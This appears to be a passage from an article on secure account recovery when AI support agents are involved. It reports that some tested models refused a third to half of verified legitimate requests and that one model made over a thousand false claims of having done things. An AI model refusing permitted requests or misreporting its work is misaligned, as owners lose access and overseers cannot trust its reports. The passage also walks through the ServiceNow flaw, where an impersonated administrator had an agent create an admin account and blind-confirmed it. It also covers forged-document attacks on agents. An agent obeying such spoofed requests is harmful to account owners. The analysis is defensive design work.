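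The second option is a user code, a secret separate from the password that the customer must give before the provider contacts her device. It stops someone who knows only her username from repeatedly sending requests to her phone. In a support chat, though, she would have to type the code to the agent, and it would probably end up in the saved conversation. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the company's system from storing the code, which is hard to reconcile with keeping transcripts. The shop would do better to collect it on a separate page.

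CIBA also differs from the shop's design in that an approval sends the company's system tokens that in effect authenticate the person in the conversation. If an impostor tricks the owner into approving, he can continue the chat as her. A company that uses CIBA for recovery therefore needs to restrict what the tokens permit, or make the owner complete the change on her own device.

### Microsoft's recovery for people who have lost everything

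CIBA works only if the owner still has a device that the provider can contact. For employees who have lost every way of logging in, Microsoft sells a separate identity check as part of Entra ID, its system for managing companies' logins. Microsoft made the feature generally available on May 7, 2026, with five outside companies to verify identities, according to its *World passkey day advancing passwordless authentication* (2026).

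The employee enters her account name on the login page and says she can't get in. Entra sends her to the outside company, which checks her government ID and uses a camera to confirm that she is physically present. If she passes, she receives a digital credential in Microsoft's Authenticator app and presents it to Entra. Entra compares her live face with the photograph on the ID, and the name on the ID with the name on the account. It then issues a temporary pass, which she uses to register a new phone or key. Microsoft presents the feature as a replacement for help-desk recovery.

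By default, only a first name and a last name connect the document to the account. The face check can't make up for this, because it compares the employee with her own document, not with a photograph her employer holds. An employee could therefore use her own genuine passport to get into the account of someone else with the same name.

Companies can also choose a looser setting, which helps people whose passports give more names than their work accounts. In Microsoft's example, a passport for Maria Elena Garcia Lopez matches an account for Maria Garcia, because each name on the account appears somewhere on the passport. By the same rule, her passport would match the account of a colleague called Elena Lopez.

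Microsoft warns that matching names alone may be too weak a check for high-risk accounts. A company can add its own program to compare the verified details with staff records or security badge lists. The program returns only whether they match, so the records stay inside the company. Without this program, Microsoft Entra may block employees who share a name with a colleague.

An honest employee needs her identity document and a phone that can run the app, and she may have neither if she has lost her bag while travelling. Microsoft estimates that 1% to 3% of users need account recovery each month, or 100 to 300 people in a company of 10,000. Employers can first test the process in a mode that checks documents without recovering accounts, to find out how many of their staff would fail the name match.

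### Adding a delay and a warning

A checking service can make mistakes, and owners can approve requests they shouldn't, so some companies add a delay during which the owner can still object.

Apple's Stolen Device Protection guards against iPhone thieves who know the passcode. When it is on, someone away from the owner's familiar places, such as home or work, can't change the Apple Account password with the passcode alone. The phone requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait, and then a second check. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, the same rule covers changing the passcode, adding another face or fingerprint, and adding or removing a trusted device or recovery contact. The feature also stops both the owner and a thief from changing these settings on Apple's account website.

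The hour gives the owner time to find another device and mark the phone as lost. In most thefts, the first face check should already stop the thief. The wait matters more if he forced the owner to unlock the phone or tricked her into looking at it, since he would have to do it again an hour later.

By default, the delay doesn't apply in familiar places, because owners make most of their changes there. This leaves the owner less protected from a housemate or colleague who has watched her type the passcode, but she can choose to require the delay everywhere.

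The delay hinders honest owners when they have a problem away from home. *Mobile*, a help page for customers of the University System of New Hampshire's IT service, warns that people must wait an hour even for legitimate changes, such as signing out of an account, and that the delay prevents staff from troubleshooting properly at their walk-up desks. An hour's wait is a much bigger problem for someone about to board a plane than for someone at a help desk.

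Google users can name up to ten recovery contacts, who need Google accounts of their own. Google's *Recovery Contacts* presents them as a fallback for people who have lost the phone that receives their codes. A user who asks a contact for help gets a number that is valid for 15 minutes and shares it with the contact, who must then choose it from three numbers.

A contact who taps at random has a one in three chance of being right, so the choice adds little protection against carelessness. It adds even less against an impostor who poses as the user on the phone, because he can read out the number. Most of the security depends on the contact recognising the person who asks. If Google still requires more proof, it puts the account on a temporary hold and notifies the owner, who can refuse the request.

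A waiting period also protects the list of recovery contacts. According to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, a new contact has seven days to accept the invitation, and the user must then wait another seven days before that contact can help. So an intruder who adds an accomplice can't use that person to recover the account immediately. Users also can't add a contact while locked out, so they have to do it before they lose access.

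Google applies a similar grace period when someone changes an account's recovery details. For seven days, Google may keep sending codes to the old ones, and a new recovery phone number may take up to seven days to take effect, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*. An intruder who replaces the owner's number therefore doesn't immediately cut her off. The delay also protects her if a support agent wrongly changes these details, provided the agent can't control the software that enforces it.

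The same grace period can hurt an owner whose phone has been stolen, because codes may keep going to the thief for a week after she registers a new number. Google's partial solution sensibly ties the wait to the strength of her proof. A trusted passkey or security key may let her speed up the change, but without one she has to wait.

A support agent should be able to explain a delay but not shorten it, because an impostor can give as good a reason for an exception as an honest customer in a hurry. The agent can still tell customers at the start how long they will wait and what proof they could find to shorten the wait.

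### How the design fails

An identity check outside the chat can still be faulty. Meta's assistant relied on a check in another part of Instagram's software, and that check failed for weeks. A company should test its checking service by attacking it without going through the agent, such as by trying to use one account's approval on another, reuse an old approval, or send a code to an unknown address.

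ServiceNow had a more serious fault of this kind. Its customers can let employees message its support chatbot from other programs, such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to work out which employee sent each message. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, found that some connections built for AI agents identified the sender by email address alone. A program also needed a secret to use the connection, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who had learned it could act as an employee, including an administrator, by supplying that employee's email address, without a password or second factor.

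On its own, this did fairly little damage, because the attacker couldn't read the replies, which went to an address the attacker didn't control. It became dangerous because ServiceNow also supplied an AI agent that could create records anywhere in the system. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new user and give it administrator rights. He then set its password through the ordinary "forgot password" page. He didn't have to trick the model, because the software had already labeled the request as coming from an administrator.

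The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record. Costello couldn't see the question, but he could guess when it would come, so he waited about ten seconds and told the agent to proceed. When the confirmation uses the same channel as the request, whoever made the request can also confirm it. If ServiceNow had sent the question to the real administrator's phone, as CIBA would, she could have refused.

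ServiceNow's description in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* confirms that someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It doesn't mention the email address or the shared secret, so those details come only from AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts a week later. It disclosed the flaw in January 2026. ServiceNow told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, and the entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists no exploitation either.

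ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent. AppOmni also recommends requiring a second factor when the system links an outside message to an employee. It warns that turning on the setting is not enough, because a separate script has to carry out the check. Without that script, the setting could appear active even though the system never checks for a second factor.

A company can also weaken a sound check by letting customers type their codes into the chat. This saves customers from opening another page, but it exposes the code to a model that an impostor may be able to manipulate and puts it in a transcript that staff may be able to read. It also teaches customers that giving codes to support is normal, which is what an impostor on the phone needs them to believe. A text message with the warning "Never share this code, even with our staff" works much better if the company's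 own agent never asks for the code.

An identity check is most likely to fail through an exception for people who can't pass it. When names don't match in Entra's account recovery, Microsoft sends the employee to the company's normal help desk. An impostor could fail the document check on purpose and then phone the desk. If the desk resets accounts for anyone who knows a manager's name, the account is no safer than it was before the company bought the new system.

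An employee who takes over a case from an agent may also trust the case too much. The ServiceNow flaw let an attacker send human support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator. In AppOmni's example, the message asked them to create an account for a contractor. Staff who see a colleague's name on such a request may assume that the software has verified the sender. The transfer should therefore show the identity check's status, taken from the checking service. While that status is "waiting", the employee should be able to do no more for the customer than the agent could.

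Some honest owners will still need an exception. For the accounts of chief executives and finance staff, Microsoft suggests that companies consider having a person review the request, either face to face or remotely. This is safer than an ordinary override if the reviewer examines evidence beyond the software's check. A company can keep exceptions rare by letting only a few trained employees who don't take calls from the public grant them, and by applying the same delay and warnings to their decisions.

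## Which powers to withhold and which to grant

A company that has moved the identity check out of the chat still has to decide what its support agent may do. The agent needs enough power to do more than recite help pages to people who have lost their accounts, but not so much that it can give those accounts to someone else.

### Four questions about each power

A company can sort the powers by asking of each one:

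1. Does it change who can log in, or where codes go?
2. Can the owner undo it in time?
3. Does it require deciding who someone is?
4. How many accounts could one flaw reach?

Owners often can't undo a takeover. In a survey behind the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2022 Consumer Impact Report Reveals Effects of Social Media Account Takeover*, 70% of victims said they had permanently lost access to the account. They had all reported the crime, so they may have fared worse than most. The center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report Webinar*, which covers all identity crime, reports that 53% of victims who lost no money had resolved their cases, compared with 9% of those who lost money.

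The number of accounts a flaw could affect matters even when the action is nearly harmless, as with a flood of unwanted reset messages. That number should mostly determine how tightly a company limits how often an agent can take an action.

An agent should never hold a power that requires it to decide who someone is, or that takes away the owner's chance to catch a mistake. It may start an action that changes access, as long as separate software requires proof before completing it, and it may handle all other recovery tasks alone.

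| Power | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the recovery steps | May do alone | Gives nobody access |
| Opening a recovery case | May do alone | Changes nothing until someone supplies proof |
| Sending a link to an address on file | May do alone | Reaches only the owner's address, if software chooses it |
| Pausing changes to login details for a day | May do alone | The owner can still use the account, and the pause ends by itself |
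| Locking an account completely | May start but not approve | Keeps a thief out, but an impostor could use it to keep the owner out |
| Collecting identity documents | May start but not approve | The agent can supply the upload page but can't tell a forgery from a real card |
| Replacing an address on file | May start but not approve | Redirects later codes and warnings |
| Removing a second factor | May start but not approve | Can leave a stolen password as the only barrier |
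| Moving a phone number | May start but not approve | Exposes accounts at other companies, where the carrier can't undo the damage |
| Revealing customer details before login | Never | Nobody can take back a fact once an impostor knows it |
| Approving someone's identity | Never | Makes every other protection depend on the conversation |
| Shortening a delay | Never | Removes the owner's time to object |
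| Silencing a notice | Never | Leaves the owner unaware that there is anything to object to |

An agent that reads the documents it collects will tend to accept them as genuine. In an experiment with seven models, *Multimodal-SEA* compared text-only attacks with attacks that added forged images, documents, websites and videos. The forgeries raised the attackers' success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents checked more of the claims that needed checking (65.1%, up from 54.7%). In one task, GPT-5.6-Sol paid for a holiday offer after finding that a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website all described it, but the attacker had supplied all four. A forged identity card and a forged electricity bill can agree in the same way, so the files should go straight to the checking service without passing through the chat.

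### Objections to the four refusals

The obvious objection to barring agents from approving identity is that companies already let people do it, and people are inconsistent and easy to persuade. When Amft and colleagues asked websites to remove a second factor, some support teams agreed because the account was barely used and they saw no harm in letting the customer in, while others refused because they thought the customer could do without an account used so little. A model with one set of instructions might at least treat both customers alike.

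Meta makes a similar argument about its moderation. A spokesman said its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). That figure covers decisions about whether accounts break the rules, not about who owns them. Even if it applied to recovery, an agent with a lower average error rate could still accept the same false story for every account.

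The objection is right about people, but it is a reason to take the power away from them too. Microsoft has done this for its consumer accounts. It does not allow human support staff to send password reset links or change account details, and it tells customers that staff can do no more than customers can do themselves with the online forms.

A company can also treat customers evenly without letting the model decide anything. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, simulates the billing line of a household utility. A separate tool compares the caller's details with the records, and no account tool works until they match. Later tools open the account that the caller verified and ignore any account number the model supplies. The software enforces the same order of steps on every call. The proof is weak, however, because a caller needs only the account number, a full name and one further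 fact, which can be the postal code or the amount of the last bill. A stolen paper bill could be enough.

Withholding customer details from an agent makes it less helpful, because it can't tell honest callers which answer they got wrong. Even so, the utility's tool returns only the result and the number of attempts left, and it locks further verification after three failures. The agent's instructions also forbid it to guess which detail was wrong or offer a corrected account number, because the model could still make these up without access to the facts. An invented hint could send an honest customer looking for the wrong bill, though it would not give an impostor real information. Customers who pass can discuss their accounts normally, so the inconvenience is mostly limited to people who can't find their details.

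Refusing to shorten a delay hurts owners most when they are in a hurry. Afghann (2025), in *How long is the wait period for Apple account password reset issue*, asked Apple's user forum about a child's account whose recovery phone number the family no longer had. The reply quoted Apple's guidance that recovery may take several days or longer and that contacting support can't shorten the wait. A reply to IanRust (2022), in *Reducing wait time for password reset*, quoted a passage about a faster route for some owners, who could enter a code sent to their main email address or give credit-card details for Apple to check with the card issuer. Apple therefore shortened the wait for owners who supplied more proof, but not for those who only gave support a more persuasive story.

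Some websites rely on a delay for most of their security. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested removed the second factor after three to 14 days and sent several warnings to the owner's mailbox during the wait. If an agent could waive the wait on these sites, almost nothing would stop someone who already had the password. Blessing and colleagues call a delay with a notice to the account holder "essential for mitigating illegitimate access".

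The strongest reason to withhold a notice is to protect someone like a woman leaving an abusive partner who can read her mail. The FCC's exception for survivors addresses this kind of danger. But an impostor can tell the same story, so when a user tells it, the agent should immediately transfer them to a trained person, before the system sends anything.

### Locking an account

An owner may have only minutes to stop a thief who is inside her account, and she may have lost the phone she would use to prove her identity. For this reason, NIST accepts weak evidence for disabling a lost authenticator. But anyone can falsely tell an agent that someone else's account is under attack.

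The problem predates support agents. *CompChall* (2011), a paper on password guessing, describes how an attacker could deliberately lock users out by entering wrong passwords. It also estimates that support would cost at least $5 per user per year if each user locked their account once every five years, which implies about $25 per lockout at 2011 prices.

Some people who lock others out of their accounts know their victims. *Shortchanged* (2024) examined consumer complaints about financial abuse by intimate partners, including four in which the abuser restricted the victim's access to an account. The paper cites earlier research in which abusers blocked accounts by repeatedly requesting passwords or by triggering an investigation. An agent that locks accounts on request would give abusers an easier method, available at any hour.

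A company can reduce the conflict by giving the agent a milder power, such as pausing changes to login details for 24 hours. During the pause, nobody, even someone already logged in, could change the password, the addresses or the second factor. A thief could still read messages or place orders, but could not make the takeover permanent. A harasser would gain little, because the owner could keep using the account.

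The pause would need limits. If the agent could renew it every day, a harasser could stop an owner from ever replacing a stolen phone. Allowing one pause a month for each account would prevent that. A recovery case should also continue during the pause and take effect when the pause ends. Otherwise, a thief could request a pause to obstruct the owner.

A complete lock logs everyone out and refuses new logins. The agent may request one, but software should apply it only after the requester supplies some proof, such as the password, or when the account's own records show signs of theft. CompChall mentions services that unlock accounts automatically after a fixed time. That works against password guessing but not against a thief who already has the password and can wait, so a lock for suspected theft should last until the owner passes the identity check. An abusive partner who knows the owner's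 password could still use it to lock her out, so a person should review any account that keeps getting locked.

### What refusals cost owners

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on September 24, 2026, and could reach only chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She asked for a review, and a chatbot told her the review had failed. She then paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes help from human agents, but still could not reach one. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which relays reporting by CBC News, says her paid support was another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

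Meta had disabled Ault's accounts for breaking its rules, so hers was not an ordinary lost login. But she had found suspicious login attempts shortly before the ban and thinks someone tried to hack her. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the two are connected, but a takeover can lead to a ban if the intruder uses the account for something the platform forbids. The Next Web, relaying the New York Times, reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and that Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

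Meta said in March that people would keep deciding appeals against disabled accounts. The Next Web reports that the company announced a bigger role for AI in these appeals the same month, and later laid off staff who had handled them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition whose demands include human review.

Small organisations have had similar trouble. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes a Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 Facebook followers, whose page Meta's software suspended over three job advertisements. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, who wrote that users often can't appeal, or they find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at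 York University, told The Canadian Press that regulation of social media should also cover access to a human.

These reports show how bad a refusal can be but not how common it is. Amft and colleagues tried to recover 71 of their own accounts and failed with 30, and four more companies had not answered when they submitted the paper. They lost six of the accounts because they couldn't contact anyone. Some companies offered no support to users of free plans, and some contact forms required an order number or other details that the researchers had never had.

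Support teams also missed easy solutions. The researchers wrote that they had lost a phone and a wallet, which would not have affected backup codes kept at home. Most of the recovery methods they had set up should still have worked, but only ten websites suggested using them. A support agent that only asked, "Did you save any backup codes?" would have done better than the other sites' support teams without holding any recovery power.

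Microsoft's strict rule stops support staff from giving accounts to thieves, but it also stops them from giving accounts back to their owners. In *Hacked please help*, Hamza298 (2026) reported in July 2026 that an intruder had changed the login name and recovery email on a Microsoft account, removed the phone number and added a new authenticator. Another forum user replied that support staff could not override the system and recommended the recovery form. An answer quoted in Microsoft Learn's *cannot reset outlook com password* explains that owners fill in the form with details such as recent email subjects, folder names and contacts, and that support can't help those who have turned on two-step verification and lost every other method.

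People who get no help from the company look for it elsewhere. *ScamChatBot* (2024) studied fake account-recovery services by posting decoy messages, such as "I lost my facebook account password", to attract the scammers who run them. If a company wrongly refuses an owner, the owner may therefore lose money as well as the account.

### Comparing takeovers with delays

Suppose a company receives a million recovery requests a year and 1% are fraudulent, so 10,000 come from impostors and 990,000 from owners. If a support agent approves 17% of the impostors, they take over 1,700 accounts. If a separate check approves only 1% of the impostors, they take over 100, but if it also wrongly refuses 5% of owners, it delays 49,500 people.

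The 17% is close to the 16.9% that He and colleagues measured for GPT-6, their most resistant model on Chinese tasks without prompt injection. The other figures are invented, and the example assumes that the agent approves every honest owner. On these numbers, the check delays about 31 owners for each takeover it prevents:

49,500 ÷ (1,700 − 100) ≈ 31

The check is therefore the better choice if a takeover does more than 31 times as much harm as a delay. That seems likely for a bank account and a wait of two days. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

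| Assumption changed | Takeovers with agent | Takeovers with check | Owners delayed by check | Delays per takeover prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 100 | 49,500 | 31 |
| 10% of requests are fraudulent | 17,000 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 3 |
| 0.1% of requests are fraudulent | 170 | 10 | 49,950 | 312 |
| Check refuses 1% of owners | 1,700 | 100 | 9,900 | 6 |
| Agent approves 2% of impostors | 200 | 100 | 49,500 | 495 |
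| Agent approves 0.6% of impostors | 60 | 100 | 49,500 | None prevented |

An agent looks attractive where fraud is rare, accounts hold little of value, or the model is very hard to fool. A hobby forum with 0.1% fraud might reasonably decide that preventing one takeover does not justify 312 delays. It could also use an easier check, such as a code sent to the address on file, which would refuse fewer owners.

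The last row is less favourable to the agent than it looks. The 0.6% comes from GPT-5.4 with a safety instruction, a setup that also refused more than half of honest requests. Under prompt injection, its 45% failure rate would mean 4,500 takeovers.

Newer models also refuse many honest people. In *Multimodal-SEA*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 7.1% of the time, but it refused 32.1% of the requests that verification had confirmed were legitimate. For MiniMax-M3, the figures were 14.3% and 51.2%. At Opus 5's rates, the agent in the illustration would allow 710 takeovers and refuse about 318,000 owners, both worse than the separate check. These models were acting as personal assistants, and one working at a support desk might refuse fewer people. But it would still do worse than the check on both counts if it approved more than 1% of impostors and refused more than 5% of owners.

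The example is also based on a low, steady rate of takeovers. If impostors found a story that worked every time, all 10,000 fraudulent requests could succeed, and more would follow as word spread. The checking service could also fail completely, as Instagram's did, so either system needs to stop recoveries automatically when the number completed suddenly rises.

The biggest weakness in the case for the check is the word "delays". Some of the 49,500 owners will never get their accounts back. If losing an account for good is as bad as having it stolen, the check does more harm than good once more than 3.2% of those owners stay locked out:

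1,600 ÷ 49,500 ≈ 3.2%

A company that installs a strict check and offers nothing to the people it refuses could easily pass that point.

### What a human reviewer should decide

Owners who fail the check need a person to review their cases, but impostors will ask for a review too. If everyone who failed the check appealed, reviewers would see 49,500 owners and 9,900 impostors. One appeal in six would be fraudulent, compared with one request in 100 at the start. If reviewers were as easy to persuade as the agent and approved 17% of the impostors, they would add 1,683 takeovers, bringing the total to 1,783. That is more than if the company had let the agent decide every request. Reviewers therefore need evidence beyond the customer's story.

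Reviewers can decide whether to accept a different kind of evidence. An owner without a passport, for example, might visit a branch or receive a code by post at an address that has been on the account for years. The reviewer chooses among alternatives the company has approved in advance, and the checking service still verifies the result.

Reviewers should also be able to reverse a suspicious series of changes. In a case like Hamza298's, the records would show that someone replaced the login name, phone number, authenticator and recovery email within a day. A reviewer could restore the earlier phone number and have the checking service send a code there. An impostor might exploit this by claiming that the real owner's new number is the fraudulent one, so the company should send notices to both the old and new addresses and wait for objections.

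A few decisions need human judgement because no software check can settle them. A reviewer could redirect a warning that would endanger an abuse survivor, or end a series of malicious locks. Redirecting a warning should require a second reviewer's agreement, and the system should record the notice it did not send. Reviewers should not be able to approve an identity without evidence or skip a delay because the customer is desperate.

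The reviewer should work from the checking service's records, because an agent's summary could describe a check that never ran. In *Multimodal-SEA*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's output on 316 Chinese tasks contained 1,038 false claims of having done something.

For valuable accounts, a second person should approve the decision, and the impostor must not be able to pose as that person. Two websites that Amft and colleagues tested asked the account's owner to approve a team member's request to remove a second factor. The researchers were the only users of those accounts, so both messages went to the same mailbox, and they approved their own requests.

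A company with a million recovery requests a year can afford this much review. At 20 minutes each, its 59,400 appeals would take 19,800 hours, or the work of roughly 12 full-time employees. The company could also have testers submit staged appeals to measure how often reviewers approve impostors or refuse account owners.

Customers must also be able to reach the reviewers. In VAmoS Part Deux, a caller who fails verification three times cannot try again, but the agent can still transfer the call to a person. Support agents need the power to transfer customers to a person in every conversation. A limit on attempts should stop an impostor from guessing, but it should still let an owner who has forgotten the answers reach a person, since the owner has no other way to recover the account.
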